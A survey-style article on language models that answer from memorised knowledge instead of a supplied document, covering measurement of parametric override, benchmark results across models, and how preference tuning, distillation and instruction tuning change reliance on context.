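# Language Models That Answer from Memory Against the Supplied Document: Effects of Preference Tuning and Training Fixes

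## What happens when a document contradicts what the model remembers

A large language model given a document and a question can answer from the document or from facts it memorised from its training text. The two usually agree. When they conflict, the model sometimes gives the memorised answer, even though the user supplied the document for it to use. How often this happens depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and how developers trained the model after its initial training on raw text.

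*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example in which a user asks GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, who currently owns Twitter. The example includes a retrieved passage reporting that Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion in 2022 and soon renamed it X, and the user tells the model to treat Musk as the owner. GPT-3.5 still answers Jack Dorsey.

That answer comes from the model's parametric knowledge, which is everything the model memorised in training and can state without a document. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. It can be wrong. "Jack Dorsey" was a poor answer to a question about who owned Twitter even before the sale, because Dorsey co-founded and ran the company, but it was publicly listed and had many shareholders. The passage about Musk is supplied context, which is text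 that a user or a retrieval system places in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this step by searching a collection for passages relevant to the question and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Researchers call it a context-memory conflict when the supplied context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers.

Such conflicts arise in ordinary use. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining a large model takes months, and facts go out of date during that time and afterwards. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from men's football. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data needs a sentence in its prompt to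 name the current champions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) summarises tests in which supplied context shifted models' answers less on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change. A RAG system may therefore work worst on questions about changing facts, where people most need it.

A private document, such as a hospital's dosing protocol, may differ from the published protocol that the model saw many times in training. A nurse who asks about the protocol wants the hospital's figure. A user may also supply a document to correct a misconception in the training text. Supplied documents can be wrong too. In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test on biomedical questions, a model fails if an incorrect passage turns its correct answer into an incorrect one.

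### Neglect and override

The Dorsey answer shows both context neglect and parametric override. Context neglect means answering without using the supplied context, whether or not the context agrees with memory. Parametric override means giving the memorised answer even though the supplied context contradicts it. Override makes neglect visible, because a model can neglect every document it receives without this showing in its answers, provided that the documents agree with what it memorised.

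The Twitter example shows how a visible conflict between document and memory can disappear. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, used an earlier version in which the passage calls Musk the owner and CEO of Twitter and the question asks for the CEO. The GPT-3.5 version they tested answered Dorsey, which they attribute to training data from before the last quarter of 2021. But according to Semafor's *ChatGPT knows Elon Musk is Twitter’s CEO*, ChatGPT later named Musk as CEO without a document, even while saying its training data ended in 2021. The passage can't show whether a model in that state used the document, because the model would answer "Elon Musk" either way.

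A model can also neglect a document that does not contradict what it remembers. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage stating only that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and asked whether he founded Microsoft. The correct response under their instructions for this kind of task is "I don't know", since the passage does not settle the question. GPT-3.5 answered yes, which is true and would probably satisfy a casual user, but the answer cannot have come from the passage.

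A citation does not show whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the cited document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model relied on that document to produce the statement. A model can produce an answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to match, which they call post-rationalization. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. A reader who checks such a citation will find the claim in the document but cannot tell whether the model would have made the same claim if given a different document.

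### The intended behaviour and the shortcut

A model should answer from the supplied document rather than from memory, whether or not what the document says is true. This is called context faithfulness. If the document is changed so that it supports a different answer, the model's answer should change too.

Let $p(a \mid q)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $a$ when given only the question $q$, and let $p(a \mid q, d)$ be the probability when it is also given the document $d$. Suppose $d$ supports answer $a$ and another document $d'$ supports a different answer $a'$. A model that uses the supplied document puts most of its probability on $a$ when given $q$ and $d$, and on $a'$ when given $q$ and $d'$.

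The shortcut is an answer that depends on the question alone:

$$p(a \mid q, d) = p(a \mid q) \quad \text{for every document } d.$$

A model that takes the shortcut answers from memory, so it gives the same answers whatever the document contains. Fouilhé and colleagues test for this with a minimal prompt, saying that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. They compare the probability of the answer in the prompt (London) with that of the memorised answer (Warsaw).

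A model that assigns a low probability to the memorised answer may be reading the document well, or it may have nothing memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by asking for the same facts without any false statement in the prompt. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test set. Those models had no memory that could override the prompt, so the fact that they followed it shows little about how they would treat a real conflict.

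The answer should change when the part of the document that determines it changes, and stay the same when other text changes. Some models also change their answers in response to irrelevant text. Cheng and colleagues tested six models by placing irrelevant passages before questions that the models could answer unaided. In over 60% of cases, the models no longer gave the answer they had learned (cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, 2026). An output that differs from $p(a \mid q)$ therefore doesn't show that the model is using the document's content.

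If the document supports $a$ and the model has also memorised $a$, a model that reads the document and a model that answers from memory will both answer $a$, so any score computed from that answer is the same for both. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 training questions, each with one document, and the model's memory already yields the documented answer to 90. A model that always reads can get all 100 right, while a model that always recalls gets 90. The incentive to read comes only from the other ten questions. If memory covers all 100, there is no incentive to read, however many times training repeats the questions.

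### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually build a language model in stages, and the difficulty above can appear at several of them because each stage scores the model's output differently.

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its parametric knowledge. It rewards the model for assigning high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The same objective also rewards using earlier text in a passage to predict later text, so the model learns both to recall information and to use the text it is given. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows, and rewards the model for reproducing example responses written by people or other models. SFT is usually called instruction tuning when the examples are responses to general instructions.

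Developers next apply preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a separate reward model to human preferences and reward the language model for responses that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and trains the language model directly to make the chosen response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which the model receives when its final answer matches an answer key, regardless of how it reached that answer.

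None of these rewards directly measures whether the model reads the document. A preference judge may check for this, and carefully chosen examples may require it, but otherwise the document affects the score only through the response. It is therefore hard to predict a training stage's effect from its name. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further after pretraining. When the document contradicted what the model remembered, the further-trained versions gave the memorised answer about 13 percentage points less often on average in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, but about 21 points more often in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's Ministral-3. Both companies combine several methods after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which method caused the change, but it does show that later training neither always weakens nor always strengthens the use of context.

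### An experiment in which accuracy rose and reading weakened

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, come closest to showing the shortcut at work during training. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own responses and a larger teacher model supplies the training signal for each next token. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, answered questions about scientific papers with the paper's text in the prompt.

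The test used two versions of each document, the original and an edited copy. The copy changed one detail that determined the answer, such as a number or the direction of a reported effect, and updated the other mentions so that the whole document supported a new answer. The question and the unrelated text stayed the same. The model then answered afresh from each version.

Distillation raised accuracy on the original documents from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the edited ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. A developer who tested only on ordinary documents would have missed the decline. Xu and colleagues also measured "evidence bypass", which is how often a model that answered a question correctly from the original document kept the same answer after the edit. It rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. They acknowledge that this comparison is weakened because the student answered different sets of questions correctly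 before and after training. The fall in accuracy on edited documents does not have that problem, and it also suggests that training made the student less responsive to the edits.

Two further results link the change to memory and to neglect. Before training, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it had no document. Distillation increased bypass by about 5 percentage points for the quarter of questions with the weakest preference and about 20 for the quarter with the strongest. When the researchers deleted the necessary evidence, so that the student should have abstained, it did so in 14.4% of cases after training, down from 22.0% before. As in the Bill Gates case, no document contradicts the answer in these failures, but the model has no support for it.

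Xu and colleagues give the explanation that the arithmetic above suggests. When training includes only one document per question, a strategy that uses the document and one that ignores it may behave identically on every example, so the training signal could fail to prevent the shortcut. This does not quite prove that the student adopted the shortcut for that reason, and Xu and colleagues present the link with prior preferences as an association, not an identified internal mechanism.

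There is also evidence that most models do more than recall stored answers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and the questions. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a reasoning question's answer depended on the replaced details, so familiarity helps. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, on one type of question. But when the models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the answer from the real one, as would be expected if they were only recalling stored answers.

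This result is only partly reassuring. The replacement also changes the names in the question, which may stop it from triggering a memorised answer, so a model could pass this test while still recalling answers to questions it recognises. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models generally ignore the document. Kortukov and colleagues likewise found that override was uncommon when real documents corrected a model's mistakes. The shortcut seems to be one end of a range, where $p(a \mid q, d)$ depends on the document for most questions but moves towards $p(a \mid q)$ when the memorised answer is strong.

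## How override is measured and how often it occurs

Published estimates of parametric override range from under 1% of answers to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers write the document that contradicts the model, which questions they keep, and what they count as an answer from memory.

### The standard test and its measures

Most researchers follow some version of this procedure:

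1. Ask the model a question without a document and record its answer.
2. Keep the question if the model has an answer of its own. Many researchers keep it only if that answer is correct.
3. Ask again with a counterfactual document, which is a passage edited to state a false answer.
4. Check whether the new answer matches the document, the memorised answer or neither.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example of a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. The edited passage has "Taiwan" in place of "Germany". A model given the edited passage follows the document if it answers "Taiwan" and overrides it if it answers "Germany".

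Let $P_c$ be the share of responses that give the document's answer and $P_o$ the share that give the original, memorised one. The memorisation ratio and the update rate are then

$$M_R = \frac{P_o}{P_c + P_o}, \qquad \text{update rate} = \frac{P_c}{P_c + P_o} = 1 - M_R.$$

For example, Bi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the simplest questions in ConFiQA, their set of counterfactual documents. The model gave the document's answer 61.5% of the time and the memorised answer 25.6% of the time. Its $M_R$ is therefore 25.6 / (61.5 + 25.6) = 29.4%, and its update rate is 70.6%. The remaining 12.9% of responses matched neither answer and are excluded from $M_R$.

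Leaving out responses that match neither answer can make a model look more reliant on its memory than it is. On ConFiQA's hardest questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the memorised answer in 30.3% of cases, the document's in 1.6% and neither in about two-thirds, yet its $M_R$ was 94.8%. On the simplest questions its $M_R$ was lower, at 82.5%, even though it gave the memorised answer more often, in 56.7% of cases.

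A low $M_R$ can also be misleading. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio may be low for some questions because the model never knew the original answer. The second step of the procedure is meant to prevent this, but researchers have carried it out in different ways.

### Replacing names in a passage

Longpre and colleagues built their documents by entity substitution. If the answer to a question was a person, place, organisation, date or number, software found it in the passage and replaced every mention with a random answer of the same type. They tested versions of T5, a Google model, that they had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of search queries answered from Wikipedia, and another on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

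After the substitution, the Natural Questions model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the NewsQA model up to 75%, depending on the questions. The Natural Questions model rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. Override also increased with model size. On questions from the training set or similar to it, $M_R$ rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

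The memory in this experiment came largely from the question-answering training. $M_R$ was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set and 1.5% on those whose answers did not. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that the model answered correctly *when given the original passage*, so a correct answer did not prove that the model remembered anything. The 1.5% figure may be low partly because the model had no memory of some answers.

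They also traced override to the training passages, which came from a retrieval system and did not always contain the answer. When the answer was missing, the model could be marked correct only by recalling or guessing it, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the passage. $M_R$ rose as the passages became less likely to contain the answer, and fell to very low levels when every training passage contained it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar effect for a model that read several passages per question during training. With reliable retrieval, its memorisation stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

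Training could also make models rely less on memory. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training set, so answers recalled from memory no longer counted as correct on those examples. The 27.1% then fell to 1.9%.

Substitution leaves flaws in the text, however. Human graders judged 84% of the substituted answers grammatical in their passages, against 98% of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of cases after substitution, against 91% before. Even when the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave some third answer at least 15% of the time. A change in the model's answer can therefore come from the edit itself and have little to do with a conflict of facts.

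### Writing a coherent passage instead

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how such flaws can inflate apparent override. In one example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produces the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answers Washington D.C., which the standard test counts as override. But the sentence still mentions the country and the monument, so a careful reader might well conclude that "London" was a mistake. ChatGPT's answer could come from memory, from these clues, or from both.

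To remove those clues, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write the contradicting passage from scratch. They first asked the tested model for an answer and supporting background, and discarded the question if the response was some form of "I don't know". They kept wrong answers, since a model can memorise those as well. They then chose a different answer, had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it, and used a separate classifier to check that the passage did so. Finally, they gave the tested model its own background text and dropped the question if the answer changed, because such a memory was not firm. This check removed between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

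The models often kept their memorised answers when the passage was made by substitution, but mostly gave them up when ChatGPT had written it. When the prompt contained two ChatGPT-written passages and none supporting the memorised answer, $M_R$ on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 2.6% for Llama-2-7B. The highest figure among the eight models was 15.8%, for Google's PaLM 2.

Models sometimes resisted even coherent passages. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning, the same test gave 2.6% for ChatGPT but 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model resisted the passage and found that most involved common sense that is hard to override or passages that did not contradict the model's memory directly enough.

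When they then supplied one passage supporting each answer, $M_R$ on PopQA rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT, 58.4% for Llama-2-7B and 65.4% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. GPT-4 showed it most clearly, since it still chose the memorised answer half the time when two passages opposed that answer and one supported it. ChatGPT leaned slightly against its memory with one passage on each side, but towards it with two on each side. The order of the passages also mattered, as $M_R$ for Llama-2-7B was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when that passage came second.

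A high $M_R$ also means something different with mixed evidence than with a single document, because one of the supplied passages now supports the memorised answer. A model that gives this answer has not necessarily neglected the context. It may have used memory to choose between two documents, which is often sensible.

### Real documents and mistaken memories

In both designs, researchers mostly use false documents to contradict a model that is correct. Users of retrieval systems more often want a true document to correct a mistaken model, and Kortukov and colleagues tested that case. They asked the model questions without a document, removed those it answered correctly, and used a classifier to remove answers that the document did not contradict. They then gave the model the real document, unedited.

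Across six question sets, the three models in the main analysis kept the wrong memorised answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama-2-7B kept it in 1.6% of cases, moved to the correct answer in 77.0%, and moved to a different wrong answer in about 21%. These percentages are shares of all answers, whereas $M_R$ leaves out the different wrong answers, so the model's $M_R$ is about 1.6 / (77.0 + 1.6), or 2%. Failures to find the right answer in the passage were more than ten times as common as override.

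The low rate is probably due partly to the coherence of real documents, and may also be due partly to the choice of questions. When a model answers a question incorrectly, it often only weakly favors that answer, so a test restricted to wrong answers may select memories that are easy to displace. This explanation fits the link Xu and colleagues found between evidence bypass and prior preference.

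Kortukov and colleagues also examined the few cases in which the model kept its wrong memorised answer. For Llama-2-7B, that answer appeared somewhere in the passage in 32% to 88% of these cases, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% of all the conflicts tested. For example, a model that has memorised Beyoncé as the headliner of a Super Bowl halftime show might still answer Beyoncé when the passage names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest.

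To test whether this was more than a coincidence, they added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama-2-7B then kept its wrong answer in 12.0% of cases, up from 0.4%. They call the effect parametric bias. Some of the increase could come from any plausible distractor, even one the model had not memorised. Still, a competent reader should have ignored the addition because of its label.

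Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore contradictory documents is not a significant practical problem. They tested a favourable setting, with a single relevant document that always contained the correct answer. Still, their result shows that the high override rates found with substituted text cannot be used to estimate how often override happens in ordinary retrieval.

### ConFiQA and the comparison of models

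Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA to measure override on facts that models should know well, and also used it in a training method covered later. They started from the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages between 2016 and 2023 and took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4 wrote a true passage around each fact. The researchers then replaced the key name and its aliases and grammatical variants, so the documents combine generated text with entity substitution.

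The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions. Single-hop questions depend on one fact, which the passage states falsely. Multi-hop questions require a chain of two to four facts, either one or all of which are false. In one example, the passage states that the footballer Bobby Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of the country where Moore holds citizenship. A model that follows the passage answers Komšić, while one that relies on memory answers Charles III.

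The table gives the published results in percent. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting $P_c$ and $P_o$ from 100.

| Model | $P_c$, single-hop | $P_o$, single-hop | Neither | $M_R$, single-hop | $M_R$, every fact in the chain false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 29.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.3 | 29.0 | 15.7 | 34.4 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 40.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 | 67.9 |
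| GPT-4 | 32.6 | 38.3 | 29.1 | 53.9 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 44.3 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 56.7 | 31.2 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

Bi and colleagues note that larger and newer models did worse. They suggest that better training makes models more confident in what they remember. The table is consistent with this explanation, but it cannot show what caused the differences.

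The models are hard to compare partly because they differ in several ways at once. Llama-3-8B differs from Llama-2-7B in its pretraining data and in everything Meta did afterwards. Only the two Llama-2 models can be compared by size within one generation, and the gap between them is five points.

The models may also differ in how many of the facts they know. ConFiQA uses popular subjects, which every model was expected to know, but it does not check each model's answers without a document. Suppose two models both override the document on half of the facts they know and follow it on every other question. If one knows 60% of the facts, its $M_R$ is 30%. If the other knows 95%, its $M_R$ is 47.5%. The second model appears much more prone to override, although both override the document at the same rate when they know the fact.

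The scoring rule may add to the gap. A response counts towards $P_c$ only if it does not also mention the original answer, and towards $P_o$ if it contains the original answer. A model that reports what the passage states and then corrects it to the original answer therefore scores as if it had ignored the passage. This could happen fairly often, because the models seldom gave only a bare answer, and it would most affect a newer model that is quicker to correct errors.

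Changing the prompt can also lower $M_R$ without any training. Bi and colleagues tested a prompt from Zhou and colleagues that tells the model to rely on the passage and presents the passage as someone's opinion. With this prompt, the single-hop $M_R$ of Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, fell from 65.4% to 26.0%.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) supports the general pattern with a better-matched comparison. The study tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, six each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It compared sizes within a family, and base models with instruction-tuned ones. Larger and instruction-tuned models tended to follow the context less.

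Their contexts were single false sentences in 19 styles, including plain statements ("London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority and sarcasm. A model counted as following the context only if it denied that Paris was the capital and affirmed that London was. There is good reason to doubt a sarcastic one-line claim, so the result may not apply to documents. It also does not hold for every model, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training made Qwen3 models follow the prompt more.

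### Tests of more recent models

Later tests cover more than override on a single false passage. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) contains about 4,900 problems of three kinds, each with a different correct response. *aiXamine* (2025), which uses the same problems in a wider set of safety tests, describes the scoring. The model should say the answer is unknown if the passage does not contain it, report the conflict if the documents disagree, and answer as the passage states if the passage contradicts common knowledge.

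Ming and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested often failed to stay faithful to the supplied passage, and that larger models were not necessarily more faithful. *HalluLens* (2025) summarises the results similarly and adds that models often fell back on common knowledge when the passage was counterfactual. It suggests that models find such passages difficult because developers train them mainly to be accurate about the world, while this task counts the factually accurate answer as wrong.

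#### When the task calls for memory

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task while keeping the facts the same. They first recorded each model's answers from memory, keeping an answer only if the model gave it under several phrasings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then prepared passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a rolling boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars and an absurd one to a dance party.

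The models included five open ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When they only had to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions between the passage and their beliefs made little difference. When they had to answer a multiple-choice question from the passage alone, and were told to set their beliefs aside, every model did worse on passages that contradicted those beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, with accuracy about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its beliefs.

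This gap shows that GPT-5.2 still drew on memory after being told not to. It does not mean that the override rate is 31%, because memory raises the score on passages that agree with it as well as lowering the score on passages that contradict it.

Sun and colleagues also gave the models the opposite instruction, to answer from their own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction, and this failed too. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. So the same model relied on memory when it should have used the document and also made the reverse error. Training a model to favour the document in every case would repair the first failure and probably worsen the second.

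Sun and colleagues also found that measurements can be wrong when a language model judges whether a free-text response matches the expected answer, as is often done, because the judge's verdict can depend on what it learned in training. In one case the expected answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The response gave that answer and repeated the passage's dangerous advice about sandpaper and motor oil, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while agreement between two humans was 0.90. The sample is small, but errors of this kind would make models look less faithful to the document than they are. Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for their main results to avoid this.

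#### When following the passage is the error

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reverses the scoring. It always counts the true answer as correct, so a model that adopts a false passage makes a mistake. Its 3,629 questions concern dated news events. Each has three generated passages, one with the true answer, one with a planted false answer and one with no answer. Every model also answers each question without a passage.

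One experiment varied the prompt while holding the passages fixed. A baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two disagreed. A "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat the passage as the primary basis for its decision. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, all five models tested adopted false answers more often under Verify than under the baseline. The rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for its o4-mini.

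Most of the new errors replaced answers that had been correct under the baseline prompt. For example, o4-mini correctly named Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary without a passage, and did so again with a false passage under the baseline prompt. Under Verify, it gave the name from the false passage, Julian Castro. Verify also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

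Lai and Huang also tested a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check, to see which part of the prompt was responsible for the increase. On 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of the false answers under the baseline prompt, 97.3% with priority alone and 95.6% under Verify. The priority rule seems to account for the increase, and the check slightly reduced it. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of either instruction.

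Questions about events after the training cutoffs make the effect of memory easier to see, because the models answered at most 10% of them correctly without a passage. Under the same baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers 42.7% of the time on older events and 92.0% on newer ones. The two sets differ in topic and difficulty, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-5.1 rejected false passages mainly when it had learned the correct answer in training, and had little ability to detect a fluent falsehood otherwise.

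Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the responses, and no human checked its judgments. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of them in a sample of 200, so judging errors are unlikely to explain shifts of 30 or 50 points. If a sentence in the prompt can change a model's responses this much, a comparison of the model before and after training has to use the same prompt, the same documents, and questions whose answers the model knew both before and after.

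## How instruction tuning first raises and then lowers reliance on context

Testing a model only before and after training can miss changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models every 50 steps during instruction tuning. Reliance on the supplied context rose sharply at first and then fell, while scores on ordinary benchmarks kept improving.

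The fall in reliance on context is surprising, because instruction tuning should teach a model to use what the user supplies. Instruction datasets contain many requests that must be answered from the supplied text, such as calculating the total price of a trip from a pasted itinerary.

Goyal and colleagues trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B. They used three public instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for up to two epochs (passes through the data). To track general progress, they averaged scores on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, factual knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension (SQuAD).

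The tests of context reliance use prompts that call for a different answer from the one in the model's memory. The world-facts test has 400 questions about fictional passages, which ChatGPT wrote. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat, so a model that follows the passage answers "Herat". The answers appear at varied positions because those in Xie and colleagues' generated passages were mostly near the beginning, which made the test easy. The biographies test swaps the names of real people, and one of its passages credits Enrico Fermi with the Mona Lisa. In the quotes test, which has no document, the model must end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder".

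When researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on TULU, the share of its responses that contained the answer the prompt called for first rose and then fell on each test. On world facts, it rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training and then declined gradually. On quotes, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. In the researchers' summary of the conflict tests, the model's reliance on context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. They call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion, and they found it with all three models and all three datasets.

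Overfitting is a poor explanation, because the peak often came well before the end of the first epoch. Ordinary forgetting does not fit either, since it would produce a steady decline rather than a rise followed by a fall. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the drop. The pattern was the same whether the researchers updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

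The benchmarks missed the problem partly because SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, so its score does not separate reading from recall.

### Which training examples cause the fall

To find the cause, Goyal and colleagues removed different kinds of examples from the training data and checked whether reliance on context still fell. They mainly used Llama-2-7B and Alpaca.

Reliance on context rose and then fell even for facts that the tuning data did not mention. The researchers removed the examples that name a country or its capital, about 5% of Alpaca, and tested the model on false passages about capitals. The result suggests a general change in how the model answered, not just stronger memory of facts repeated in Alpaca. Such repetition could have explained the fall if, for example, Alpaca had reinforced that Paris is the capital of France and so made the model less likely to follow a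 passage that names Lyon.

Reliance on context also fell when the researchers trained only on the Alpaca examples that include context, which make up about 30% of the dataset. It fell again when they trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. A shortage of examples with context therefore cannot be the only cause of the decline.

Removing the examples that were easiest without their context largely stopped the fall. For each example, the researchers computed the perplexity of the target response without the context. Perplexity is low when the model gives the response a high probability. They then dropped the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity. With this filter, reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. The smaller dataset is unlikely to be the reason, because keeping only the examples with a context had cut Alpaca by about 70% without stopping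 the fall. However, benchmark scores were lower than with the full dataset.

The examples that remain are mostly context-critical, meaning that the model could not answer without the context. A question about which instrument Emmy played is context-critical because nothing in the pretraining data identifies this Emmy. The same question about Einstein is non-context-critical for any model that has memorised that he played the violin. Fewer examples are therefore context-critical for a model that has memorised more.

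A long response can also be partly non-context-critical because, during SFT, the model predicts each token of the target response given the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the context names a country and the instruction asks for its five leading goalscorers. Given the first player's name, the model can infer the country and recall the other four, so only the first name strongly trains the model to use the context.

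### Why the balance shifts during training

The filtering experiments show which examples cause the harm, but not why it appears only after reliance on context has risen. Goyal and colleagues explain this timing with a one-layer transformer, a much simplified version of the network inside a language model.

Each input has three tokens, [context, subject, relation], such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. The correct answer is the context token, Bangkok. The model spreads its attention over the three tokens, and each token adds to the scores of the possible answers in proportion to the attention it receives. If $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_r$ are the attention weights, and $v(\cdot)$ is the list of scores that a token contributes, the total is

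$$z = \alpha_c\, v(c) + \alpha_s\, v(s) + \alpha_r\, v(r).$$

The context token raises the score of "Bangkok" because the model can copy that token. The subject token, "Thailand", also raises the score if the model memorised the capital in pretraining. Attention to the context therefore represents reading the answer from the document, while attention to the subject represents recalling it from memory.

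In a context-critical example, the subject makes no answer more likely than any other, so only the context helps. In a non-context-critical example, the subject and the context both help, but the analysis assumes that the subject supports the correct answer more strongly. Attention is initially split equally between the context and the subject, with none on the relation.

Training adjusts the attention weights to raise $p$, the probability of the correct answer $a$. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the push that one example exerts on attention to the context is proportional to

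$$\alpha_c\,\alpha_s\,(1-p)\,\big[v_a(c) - v_a(s)\big],$$

where $v_a$ is the score a token gives to the correct answer. The bracket determines the direction. It is positive for a context-critical example, which moves attention towards the context. It is negative for a non-context-critical example, which moves attention towards the subject even though the context also contains the right answer. Reading and recalling agree in that case, but recalling makes the answer more probable, so it earns a lower loss.

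The size of the push depends partly on the factor $1-p$, so an example that the model already answers with near certainty has almost no effect. To illustrate this with invented probabilities, suppose the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds of example and each example's push is $1-p$.

| | $p$, context-critical | Push towards context | $p$, non-context-critical | Push towards memory | Balance |
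|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of tuning | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 towards context |
| After attention has moved to the context | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 towards memory |

At the start of instruction tuning, the model does badly on the context-critical examples, so they have the larger effect on training and attention moves to the context. This nearly solves them but makes the model slightly worse on the other examples, whose answers memory supported more strongly. Those examples then have the larger effect, and attention moves back towards memory. If the model now receives a passage that contradicts its memory, it is more likely to give the memorised answer than it was when its reliance on context peaked.

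Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for two training updates. They divide the probability of the context's answer by the combined probability of that answer and the memorised one, which gives the update rate in terms of probabilities. This ratio rises with the first update and falls with the second. They also prove that adding recall examples with no context, such as [Thailand, capital], increases the push towards the subject.

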